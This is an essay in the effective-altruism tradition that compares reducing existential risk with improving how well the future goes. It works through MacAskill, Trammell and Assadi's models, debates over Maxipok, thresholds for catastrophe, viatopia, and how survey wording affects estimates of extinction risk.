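| Future | "Extinction or permanent disempowerment" | Within 0.1 points of zero |
|---|---|---|
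| An AI takes control for good and creates a future worth 0.6 | Not surviving | Surviving |
| A human dictator rules for ever and achieves almost nothing of value | Surviving, if humanity keeps control when one human has it | Not surviving |
| A pandemic kills all humans, and another species on Earth later builds a good civilisation | Not surviving, if "extinction" means human extinction | Surviving |
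| An AI takes control and fills space with suffering | Not surviving | Surviving |

MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other life on Earth would develop a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* alone died out. If they are right, a pandemic that killed every human might leave a good chance of Surviving in their sense, and preventing it would raise S by less than one would expect from the number of deaths.

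### Five futures and four thresholds

The 0.1-point threshold is a choice, and an example shows how much the comparison depends on it. Suppose events this century will determine which of five futures we get.

| Future | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-worthless AI takeover | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 0.000075 |
| Bad lock-in | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
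| Pleasant but mediocre future | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| Near-best future | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The expected value is the sum of the last column, about 0.152. To find S and F, we have to decide which rows count as failures to survive. At the 0.1% threshold, extinction and the AI takeover do. Their combined probability is 0.20, so S is 0.80. The other three futures contribute 0.1515 to the expected value. Dividing this by 0.80 gives an F of about 0.189, and R is then about 17. The table gives the results for other thresholds.

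| What counts as failing to survive | S | F | S × F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.95 | 0.160 | 0.152 | 100 |
| Any future worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible one | 0.80 | 0.189 | 0.152 | 17 |
| Less than 5% | 0.65 | 0.231 | 0.150 | 6 |
| Less than 50% | 0.10 | 0.950 | 0.095 | 1/171 |

If only extinction counts as not surviving, non-flourishing is 100 times as large a problem as not surviving, but with a threshold of 50%, not surviving is 171 times as large. The five futures have the same probabilities and values in every row, so two people could agree about all of them and still disagree about R by a factor of 17,000.

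R changes so much because "solving" a problem means something different in each row. In the model, solving the problem of not surviving turns every failed future into an average surviving one. If only extinction counts as failure, this replaces a 5% chance of extinction with a 5% chance of a future worth about 0.16. With a threshold of 50%, only the near-best future counts as surviving, so solving the problem means replacing the other four futures with the near-best one. That would achieve almost everything an altruist could want, and Flourishing could then only raise the value from 0.95 to 1.

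A good reason to prefer a low threshold is that the model counts failed futures as worth nothing, which is nearly true at 0.1%. At 50%, the model leaves out all the value of the mediocre future, which is the most likely of the five. S × F is then 0.095, more than a third below the true expected value of 0.152.

This error doesn't explain the reversal, though. If we corrected it by giving failed futures their average value, about 0.063, instead of 0, solving the problem of not surviving would add slightly less, and R would rise from 1/171 to about 1/160. So survival would still be far more important at a threshold of 50%, even in an exact version of the model.

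Someone deciding what to work on will learn more from looking at a particular change. Suppose a campaign moves one percentage point of probability from the bad lock-in to the mediocre future. Expected value rises by 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.0009, whatever the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1%, both futures count as surviving, so the campaign raises F and is flourishing work. At 5%, the lock-in is a failure but the mediocre future isn't, so S rises from 0.65 to 0.66 and the campaign is survival work. F falls slightly because the mediocre future is worse than the average surviving one. At 50%, both futures are failures, so neither S nor F changes and the campaign has no value in the model.

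These percentages are shares of the value of the best feasible future, whereas Greaves's α is a share of the value expected beforehand. In this example, a future is a catastrophe under an α of 50% only if it is worth less than about 0.076, half of the expected value. The bad lock-in then counts as a catastrophe and the mediocre future doesn't, just as with the 5% threshold, so S is 0.65 and R is 6. Misreading the 50% as a share of the best feasible future would give an R of 1/171.

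The choice of threshold wouldn't matter much if nearly all likely futures were either almost worthless or almost ideal. Michael Aird seems to have expected something like this. Replying to *How would you define "existential risk?"* (Linch, 2021), an EA Forum post asking for better definitions, he doubted that people's estimates of existential risk would change much if a catastrophe had to destroy 99% of humanity's potential, instead of 75%, to count as existential. But in the example, the mediocre future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, so being locked into it destroys 90% of what was possible. This lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 75% but not at 99%, which alone changes the risk by 55 percentage points.

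### Fussy and easygoing views

Whether many futures lie between worthless and ideal depends on one's moral view. In *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay in the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call a view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. They define a future's value using gambles. A future is worth 0.1, for example, if getting it for certain would be as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and "near-best" if worth more than 0.9. They then suppose that we survive but that people make no more serious effort than today to bring about the best outcomes. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures would be very unlikely under those conditions, say, below 1%.

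They think most plausible views are fussy, partly because one serious flaw can ruin an otherwise wonderful future. People might live in freedom and abundance but mistreat the digital minds that greatly outnumber them, ban the most valuable experiences, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth averages 0.73, but its value is only about 0.03.

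MacAskill and Moorhouse take 0.48 as the value of a best feasible future in this model. If futures worth less than 0.1% of that count as existential catastrophes, about 12% of futures would qualify. Raising the threshold to 5% would increase the share to about 68%, and raising it to 50% would increase it to more than 98%. None of these futures involves extinction, and many of them do fairly well on most factors. On a fussy view, a 50% threshold therefore classifies nearly every future in which humanity survives as an existential catastrophe.

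Some views are fussy because they make value depend on scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On such a view, even the 0.1% threshold can be demanding. A civilisation would need 20 million galaxies to reach it, even if it used them all in the best possible way.

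MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most views that put an upper limit on how much value there can be are fussy too. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Over such a small range, value still grows almost in proportion to resources.

If the limit applies only to the difference that humanity makes, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. It might apply separate limits to each. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around a single star is already more than halfway to the upper limit, and that the view treats good and bad symmetrically. One star's worth of suffering would then stop a civilisation spanning 10^22 stars from being mostly great, however good the rest of it was. If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, it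 does seem easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. A future with a million galaxies of suffering, balanced by happiness elsewhere, would be no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great.

In an illustration with made-up numbers, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people. They give it a value of 0.8 if value has an upper limit and 0.0001 if it doesn't. Because 0.0001 is below 0.001, an event that guaranteed this utopia and ruled out anything better would, on the unlimited view, be an existential catastrophe even by MacAskill and Trammell's strict standard. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against thinking of near-zero futures as barren or hollow, since a future worth 0.00001 could still be far better than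 the world today, with real joy and freedom.

The threshold matters less to someone with an easygoing view. If the mediocre future in the example were worth 0.8 instead of 0.1, raising the threshold from 0.1% to 50% would lower R from about 2 to about 0.4. That still changes which problem is larger, but neither would be overwhelmingly more important than the other. With the original value of 0.1, the same change lowers R from 17 to 1/171.

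### A bar for astronomically good futures

William Kiely thinks a definition is wrong if it calls something a catastrophe when the future will still be "extremely, mind-bogglingly good". In another reply to Linch, he proposed that an event that locks in an astronomically good future should never count as an existential catastrophe, however small a share of the best feasible value that future has. He suggested setting the threshold at a fixed amount of value instead of at 1%, 50% or 90% of the optimum. On a scale where the experiences of the world's billion happiest people in 2020 were worth 10^9 units over that year, an astronomically good future would have to be worth more than 10^30 units.

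One unit is therefore about one very happy year of life. If we take Bostrom's 10^34 years of life as the best feasible future, Kiely's threshold is 0.01% of it, a tenth of MacAskill and Trammell's. The "near-worthless" AI takeover in the example, with a value of 0.0005, would be worth 5 × 10^30 happy years, so Kiely would count it as astronomically good, and R would go back up to 100. He accepts this kind of result, and would not call it an existential catastrophe if an AI used the universe far less well than it could but still filled it with "amazing conscious minds".

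A fixed threshold has the advantage of staying the same when people discover that more value is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that in the 1920s cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If value grows in proportion to resources, a future that had seemed worth 0.1 of the best feasible one would turn out to be worth less than a ten-billionth. Under any threshold set as a share of the best feasible future, such a discovery could reclassify a fairly good future as an existential catastrophe, even though nothing in that future had changed.

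But some futures that seem wonderful fall below Kiely's threshold. A common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people lasting a billion years would contain 10^20 years of life, which is far too few. Kiely may accept this, since he says that some futures in which we never leave the solar system should count as existential catastrophes. But someone who shares his intuition might want a threshold low enough for this utopia to meet.

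Total utilitarians have a more basic objection. The gap in value between the best feasible future and an astronomically good one might be far larger than the gap between the astronomically good one and extinction. If so, a definition under which only the smaller loss is a catastrophe doesn't show where most of the value is at stake. Kiely could answer that total utilitarians can call the larger loss a failure to flourish and still give it priority. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also replied to Linch, would rather talk directly about losing expected value than divide outcomes into catastrophes and non-catastrophes.

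### Futures worse than extinction

Values on the scale can fall below −1. MacAskill and Trammell count a future with more suffering than good as near zero, and so as a failure to survive, if its value is between −0.001 and 0. If its value is much lower than that, then by their definition we have survived, and the future has very low Flourishing. They explicitly place risks of astronomical suffering, often called s-risks, under Flourishing.

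This is far from ordinary usage. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an EA Forum post that uses Ord's definition, describes a large overlap between catastrophes of suffering and existential catastrophes. A global totalitarian regime that keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations would be both. But a catastrophe of suffering need not be existential. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks, imagines a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thought the happiness outweighed the suffering might even regard this as humanity's full potential, in which case it would not be an existential catastrophe.

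In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things deserve roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones. If a universe full of happiness is worth 1, the mixed universe is worth between −0.25 and −1.75 by those weights. He would have to judge it worse than extinction, but in his model it would count as survival.

The model has to count terrible futures as survival for the same reason that it needs a low threshold. S × F is a good approximation only if the futures it leaves out have a value close to 0, and terrible futures have a value far below 0. Suppose we move two percentage points of probability from the bad lock-in in the example to a future worth −1. Expected value falls to about 0.131. If the model counted that future as a failure to survive, it would give it a value of 0, the same as extinction, and put expected value at about 0.151.

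Counting the terrible future as surviving gets the total right, but it makes S a strange thing to maximise. With the 0.1% threshold, S is still 0.80 after the change, because the terrible future has replaced a different way of surviving. Replacing the terrible future with extinction would raise expected value by 0.02 but lower S to 0.78, so a person who aimed only to raise S would have to prefer the torture to extinction.

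## What the contrast adds to the aim of reducing existential risk

An altruist who aims only to raise S follows a version of Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom introduced the rule in 2002 and restated it in 2013. People who follow it never have to ask how good an OK outcome is, so if the rule is good advice, the contrast between survival and flourishing makes little practical difference. Whether it is good advice depends on how many likely futures lie between catastrophe and the best feasible one, and on whether anything we do now could move us from one of them to another.

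Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are clearly moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He recommended it because altruism that people are willing to direct anywhere is scarce, and he didn't want them to use it on projects that feel good but achieve far less. He also distinguished Maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case result. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, so the worst case is imminent extinction whatever we do. Under maximin, we should therefore do whatever is best if extinction is imminent, which Bostrom suggested would mean partying.

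### Beckstead's challenge and Bostrom's reply

One objection to Maxipok is that it is too narrow. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) calls any lasting shift in how the world develops a trajectory change. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, and the writing of the US Constitution is a smaller one. The men who wrote it could easily have written something different, and it is now hard to amend. The invention of the light bulb was probably not a trajectory change, because someone else would soon have invented it if Edison hadn't.

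Bostrom argued that the future could be so valuable that our effects on it matter more than anything else we do. He compared reducing existential risk with speeding up progress and with helping people today, but not with other trajectory changes, and Beckstead saw no general reason to expect it to beat them all. Preventing extinction would do more good than making the future a millionth better, but a bigger problem can be harder to solve or already have plenty of people working on it. Beckstead suggested keeping Bostrom's argument but concluding that what matters most is how we change the world's trajectory. He admitted that this advice is less focused.

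Bostrom replied in an email that Beckstead published below his essay. He wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until one arrives at "maximize expected good" and has achieved "perfect sterility". He pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since being permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state is one. He said the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if many equally plausible futures differ in value by small degrees.

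Bostrom had two reasons to expect a sharp division. Extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and he reported "a thought" that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. But he also wrote that in some scenarios the quality of global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the long-term outcome might vary with it. He had therefore already described conditions under which his rule would be a poor guide, though he left open how often they hold.

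### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi argue that these conditions do hold. Their case against Maxipok has four steps:

- Maxipok is good advice only if nearly all the good we can do for the distant future comes from making existential catastrophe less likely.
- This could be true because almost all likely futures are either near-worthless or near-best, or because nothing short of an existential catastrophe has lasting effects.
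- Likely futures probably don't divide so neatly.
- Other events can have lasting effects, since AI-enforced institutions or the settlement of space may lock in values this century.

They conclude that people who care about the distant future should also try to improve whatever becomes permanent, and to influence when it does.

To make the first step precise, they compare an action x with a baseline b, in which you simply waste the time or money you could have used. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes expected value by

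ΔEV = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, the part of its value that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. P and K play much the same roles as S and F in MacAskill and Trammell's model.

MacAskill and Assadi apply the formula to a case they call "Strong World Government", in which advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone. Uniting the world's governments into a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at every later time.

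Let the value of the future without the world government be 1. Forming the government raises P from 0.99 to 1 and lowers K from 1 to 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. A 5% loss is much too small to be an existential catastrophe on any of the usual definitions, so following Maxipok would mean forming the world government even though it makes the future worse in expectation.

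Suppose the governments could also improve vaccines, which would halve the risk of extinction, or reform a treaty, which would make the future 2% better if humanity survives.

| Action | P | K | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing useful | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Form the world government | 1 | 0.95 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Improve vaccines | 0.995 | 1 | +0.005 | 0 | +0.005 |
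| Reform the treaty | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Under maxipok, the world government ranks first, and reforming the treaty ties with doing nothing. By expected value, reforming the treaty ranks first and the world government last.

The verdict on the world government depends on the numbers, though. The two choices would be equally good if the extinction risk were 5%. The example also covers only this century's risk. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk every century and a world government always removed it, the answer would change after six centuries, because the chance of surviving that long without the government is 0.99^6, or about 94%, which is less than 95%. People who support strong measures against extinction often have this kind of recurring danger in mind.

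The formula also divides the credit somewhat arbitrarily when an action changes both P and K. Suppose an action raises both from 0.5 to 1. Expected value rises from 0.25 to 1, and the formula attributes 0.25 of the gain to existential impact and 0.5 to trajectory impact. Valuing the extra chance of survival at the new K instead of the old one would be equally reasonable, and it would swap the two figures. This hardly matters for small changes like those in the table. But for an action that transforms the world's prospects, there may be no good answer to how much of the benefit was survival and how much was flourishing.

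MacAskill and Assadi use these terms to restate Maxipok as a claim about the decisions that matter most for the distant future. In those decisions, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, the claim could be that any action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact also achieves at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. The treaty reform would be a counterexample if the choice in the table were important enough, since it is the best action overall and has no existential impact.

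### Whether the future is all or nothing

MacAskill and Assadi think the main defence of Maxipok is a claim they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the value of the difference our civilisation makes to the universe will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one close to zero and the other very high, and nothing we do can move it outside them. To get from Dichotomy to Maxipok, they also assume that we can meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the low cluster, and that differences within each cluster are very small compared with the gap between them.

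They call these assumptions fairly innocuous, but the assumptions have to be quite strong for the argument to work. In "Strong World Government", futures worth 0.95 and 1 could easily belong to the same high cluster. The difference between them is only a twentieth of the gap between survival and extinction, but it still outweighs a one-percentage-point change in the risk of extinction. So differences within the high cluster have to be small compared with the gap multiplied by the change in probability we can bring about. If we can lower the risk by at most one percentage point, even a cluster as narrow as 1% of the gap may be too wide, unless improvements within it are equally hard to achieve. Bostrom's remark about very good and very bad futures is much looser than this requirement.

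A defender of Dichotomy could say that **good civilisations converge**, so that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible will go on to achieve, say, 90% of it. MacAskill and Assadi reply again with the example of the dictator who doesn't care what is valuable or avoids finding out. Cultural evolution might push every society towards the same form, but future people would probably understand such pressures and could agree to resist them. Great wealth might not make people generous either, even if each person's selfish wants are limited. If everyone wants to be the richest person in the world, for example, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

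A commenter on the paper suggested a better argument for convergence. People who want to do whatever turns out to be right, but aren't sure what that is, should come to agree as they share their evidence. This seems plausible, though they could all agree and still be wrong. The commenter acknowledged that the argument doesn't work for someone who just wants to help chickens and someone else who just wants to help cows, because they don't disagree about any facts.

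Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit and most surviving civilisations would get close to it. This fails if the limit is so high that many futures would fall well short of it. But if the limit is too low, we may already be near it, and the future no longer offers the enormous gains that made longtermists care about existential risk. One advantage of views with such a limit is that they don't require you to give up a great deal for a minuscule chance of a fantastically good outcome.

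MacAskill and Assadi's main objection is that badness doesn't seem to have a limit. They imagine a future solar system full of beings who suffer excruciatingly throughout very long lives, and ask whether to gamble on a technology that might painlessly end civilisation first but might instead make the hell ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper says below 10%, which seems to be a slip.) The objection depends less on the exact figure than on the idea that making a hell bigger always makes it worse.

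If value has a low ceiling and no floor, bad futures can range from slightly to astronomically bad rather than forming a single cluster. With about 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst future we could create is more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the best is above it. Anyone who gives that worst future a chance of more than one in 10^22 must then conclude that human survival is bad in expectation. This disturbing conclusion would be a reason to promote extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

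The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than nearly all the others people are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. On this view, a civilisation that makes valorium would have an enormously good future, and making anything else would produce almost no value by comparison. Their threshold is that the best uses must be a thousand times as valuable as the average of the lesser positive uses.

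The important comparison is between the best uses of matter and the ones that future people will probably choose. The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless isn't enough to settle this, because people don't choose at random. General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

Human experience offers a little evidence that some pleasures are far more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the bliss before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In a survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though that is far short of a thousand times. There is also some evidence that pleasure, like perceived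 brightness or loudness, grows only with the logarithm of whatever causes it, which would make extreme experiences less extreme. These findings are compatible if pleasures differ modestly within a kind but enormously between kinds. For example, having twins might be less than twice as good as having one baby, while having one baby might be many times better than eating ice cream.

You can also ask whether you would give up ten years as good as the best moments of your life for three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad. MacAskill and Assadi think most people would keep the ten years, or at least hesitate, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. But nobody has had that experience. Evolution may also have limited human joy. An animal can lose all its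 chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so terrible pain was more useful than equally intense pleasure. Other kinds of minds might not have this limitation. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems right.

### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, the groups that produce it might control only part of space, as in the earlier example of a divided future worth 0.3. Depending on their share, the future could have anywhere from almost none to almost all of the maximum value. Individuals might also divide their own resources between good causes, selfish ends and moral mistakes. Slightly increasing the share of groups with better values would make the future slightly better without preventing anything drastic.

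Another commenter pointed out that this argument works best for a small number of groups. Suppose each group has a 30% chance of using its resources in the best way and otherwise achieves nothing. With two equal groups, the future is worth 0, 0.5 or 1. With a hundred equal and independent groups, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and the value will very probably be between 0.2 and 0.4. We can then predict fairly well how good the future will be if we survive until the groups divide up space, and surviving until then may matter most. But people could still change the average. If better moral education before the division raised each group's chance from 30% to 33%, the future would be 10% better in expectation.

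MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that we should be uncertain about how value is distributed across possible futures. If you think it equally likely that futures cluster tightly near 0 and 1 and that they spread evenly between the two, you should give a 40% chance to a future worth between 0.1 and 0.9. That is too much in the middle for the distribution to be dichotomous.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick. If much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, it might make sense to act as if it were true even while doubting it. For instance, someone might think that morality matters more if there are objective moral truths, and that civilisations would converge on them. MacAskill and Assadi answer that civilisations could ignore objective truths just as easily as any others. They also consider several ways to compare how much is at stake on different moral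 theories. None of these methods implies that the best futures are better if value has an upper limit than if it doesn't.

On some of these ways of comparing theories, more is at stake if valorium is far better than everything else. But if we give extra weight for this reason to a view on which the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest, we should give even more to a view on which they are 100,000 times better, and more still if they are 10 billion times better. Unless your confidence in these views falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme view you can think of will always dominate, and the expected value of the best uses will not be finite. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to extreme views. I think it shows only that the method has a serious problem, as does every alternative found so far.

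### A heuristic cannot be false

One of Owen Cotton-Barratt's objections in the EA Forum discussion of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* was that it is a "type error" to discuss what follows if Maxipok is false. He thought a rule of thumb can give good advice more or less often than the alternatives, but can't be true or false. He uses "strong maxipok" for the claim that nearly everyone who impartially cares about consequences should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle. That claim could be false, and he says he has argued against it himself because other rules may work better.

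"Strong World Government" shows that Maxipok sometimes gives the wrong answer, which Bostrom never denied. Deciding whether to abandon it requires knowing how often such cases arise and whether people would do better by following another rule. Cotton-Barratt complained that MacAskill and Assadi suggest alternatives without arguing that pursuing them would do more good. He granted that the full paper openly replaces Bostrom's rule with a more exact principle, but he wasn't sure he would have accepted that principle even when he generally believed in Maxipok.

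This criticism of how much the paper proves seems fair to me, but the strong version isn't a straw man. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) had already complained on the EA Forum that longtermists had come to treat Bostrom's rule of thumb as a nearly absolute principle without rigorously defending the change.

### A weaker Dichotomy

Cotton-Barratt found the paper's version of Dichotomy implausible from the start, and doubted that Bostrom would have accepted it in 2013. Cotton-Barratt is more sympathetic to the weaker claim that most harmful lock-ins would leave us with less than 10% of the value of worlds without one. If that is true, an altruist who follows Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

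MacAskill's own work gives this claim some support, depending on the baseline. In the model from *No Easy Eutopia*, where value is the product of five factors, about 81% of futures are worth less than a tenth of the best feasible one, so most lock-ins might ruin the future. But Cotton-Barratt measures the loss against worlds without a lock-in. An average future in this model is worth about 6% of the best feasible one, and only about 32% of futures are worth less than a tenth of that average. So "most" is correct if the baseline is the best feasible future, but wrong if it is the average one. The weaker Dichotomy is more plausible if societies that avoid lock-in tend to correct their mistakes and end up much better than average.

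Cotton-Barratt says the word "most" is important in his claim, since it allows for exceptions such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. The world government is another exception, since it loses only 5%. The weaker Dichotomy could therefore still make Maxipok a good guide to many decisions, but it doesn't justify Maxipok as a precise principle.

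### Agreeing on what to avoid

Another participant in the discussion defended Maxipok on political grounds, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding. The commenter worried that giving up Maxipok leads towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps that one actor takes alone to settle how the future will go. Tremlett (2025), who moderated an earlier debate on the forum, raised a similar point in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. One of Tremlett's sample questions asked whether any way of improving the future is as widely supported as reducing the risk of extinction.

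Governments can easily agree on the value of survival in the everyday sense, which is a good reason to cooperate on preventing extinction. It is a weaker defence of Maxipok, because the definition of existential catastrophe includes much more than extinction. Governments that agree about asteroids may disagree about whether a particular world order is a permanent dystopia, and some might want to lead that order. Some work on flourishing, meanwhile, doesn't require agreement on a positive vision. For example, MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, which countries with opposed values could each support for fear that another would acquire them first.

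On the newsletter page for *Against Maxipok*, a reader made the more basic objection that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Some people want to stop AI development, while others want to press on so that responsible developers solve alignment before careless ones build a misaligned system. If we don't know which is safer, telling us to minimise risk doesn't help much. But we know even less about how to make the distant future slightly better, so this uncertainty isn't a reason to prefer flourishing.

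### Whether to keep the labels

Some people think the contrast between survival and flourishing is redundant because a broad definition of existential catastrophe already covers both. Bostrom's reply to Beckstead is similar, and the objection holds for the permanent dictatorship, since people can see why it is worth preventing without the word "flourishing".

One could broaden the definition further, so that even the world government's 5% loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Maxipok would then give the right answer in MacAskill and Assadi's case, because accepting the government would make catastrophe certain, while rejecting it would leave only a 1% chance. But suppose the bioweapons carry a 50% chance of extinction. Rejecting the government now has an expected value of 0.5, and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95. The broadened rule still rejects the government, because it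 treats a 5% loss as equivalent to extinction, and a 50% chance of catastrophe is lower than 100%. No choice of threshold fixes this, because Maxipok minimizes the probability of catastrophe regardless of severity.

We need some way to talk about improvements that don't prevent a catastrophe, and "flourishing" is a reasonable name for their goal. Using the term helps people who work on existential risk remember to ask about K as well as P. This modest role doesn't require a clean boundary between survival and flourishing. As in the example with five futures, a campaign can count as survival work at one threshold and flourishing work at another, but it does the same amount of good either way.

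Arepo would prefer to drop the term "existential catastrophe" and work with expected value. On the usual definitions, an existential catastrophe need not threaten anyone's existence or even seem like a catastrophe to people alive at the time. If everyone adopted a moral view that doesn't add up everyone's welfare, and nobody settled space as a result, that would count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo favours adding up welfare, but thinks the vocabulary shouldn't assume that view.

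Arepo also thinks that people should reserve categories for things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, rather than in degree, like hills and mountains. Whether humanity can recover from a disaster is a matter of degree. In Arepo's model, even the 2008 financial crisis had some chance of leading to premature extinction. On this view, asking whether a disaster is "unrecoverable" is less useful than asking how much it lowers the chance that civilisation ever reaches the stars.

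Bostrom's complaint about sterility applies to "maximise expected value". Everyone in this debate judges the other rules by that standard, but it doesn't tell you which possibilities to investigate. Arepo still relies on a contrast, arguing that people should ask about the quantity of future life separately from its quality because the two questions are so different. This is close to the contrast between survival and flourishing, but the boundary is easier to apply. Arepo's division would put the permanent dictatorship under quality and a permanent fall to a small population mostly under quantity, although Bostrom counts both as existential catastrophes.

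### Viatopia

One could aim for a condition that requires both goals instead of choosing between them. MacAskill calls such a condition viatopia. *Why viatopia is important* describes it as a state of the world from which society can guide itself to near-best outcomes. Unlike a utopia, it need not be especially good to live in, and nobody has to know in advance what the best outcomes are.

A society can't guide its own future if it is extinct or trapped under a permanent dictatorship, so reaching viatopia requires avoiding most existential catastrophes. People must also be able to notice their moral mistakes and willing to correct them, which Maxipok requires only if the mistakes would be catastrophic. Several measures in *Beyond Existential Risk* fit the aim of reaching viatopia: slowing AGI development through international agreements to give people more time to think, spreading power over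 AGI across countries and companies, and using AI systems to help people reflect on their values before anything becomes permanent.

In his 2013 reply to Beckstead, Bostrom similarly suggested that people with different views might all work towards a civilisation we could trust to resolve moral questions well where evidence and argument can resolve them, and to find widely acceptable compromises where they can't. He also proposed Maxipok, so he evidently saw no conflict between it and this goal.

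We know little about what such a civilisation would need. Honesty, cooperation and freedom to argue seem likely to help, but a society could have all of these and still lack something essential that nobody has thought of. Committing to one design early would therefore be risky, and countries that can't agree on values may not agree on a procedure for reflection either. Viatopia also shares a problem with definitions based on potential, because a society that can guide itself to a near-best future might not do it, just as dictators could give up power but probably won't.

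Viatopia is a better target than Maxipok in the "Strong World Government" case. Suppose a society that survives has a 60% chance of reaching viatopia without the world government and a 55% chance with it, because authoritarian control makes mistakes harder to correct. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.60, or 59.4%, without the government and 55% with it. Someone who wants to maximise the chance of viatopia would therefore reject the government, but would accept it if it lowered a surviving society's chance only from 60% to 59.5%.

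But a rule of maximising the chance of viatopia would still be all-or-nothing. A comfortable world permanently stuck at 0.3 is not a viatopia, so under this rule it would count as no better than extinction. If viatopia came to seem unattainable, the difference between that world and extinction would be most of what was left to care about.

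## How ambiguous wording distorts risk estimates and priority comparisons

Comparing survival with flourishing requires probabilities, which most people take from surveys and forecasts. People sometimes quote three figures together as evidence that the risk this century is high. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilisation would collapse by then, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. Ord's figure is close to the conference's but also covers permanent dystopias and collapses that people survive. The participants were therefore more pessimistic than Ord, and possibly much more. Rees's figure isn't comparable with either, because a civilisation that collapses might recover.

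### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. AI has changed so much since then that the numbers are now a record of what researchers thought in 2023, but the wording of the questions is still instructive.

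Each participant answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In two questions, the cause was future AI advances, and in the third it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A probability of at least 10% was given by 47% and 41% of respondents to the two questions about AI advances, and by 51% of respondents to the question about losing control.

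Estimates were slightly higher for the more specific question, which is odd. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Different people answered each question, and perhaps naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

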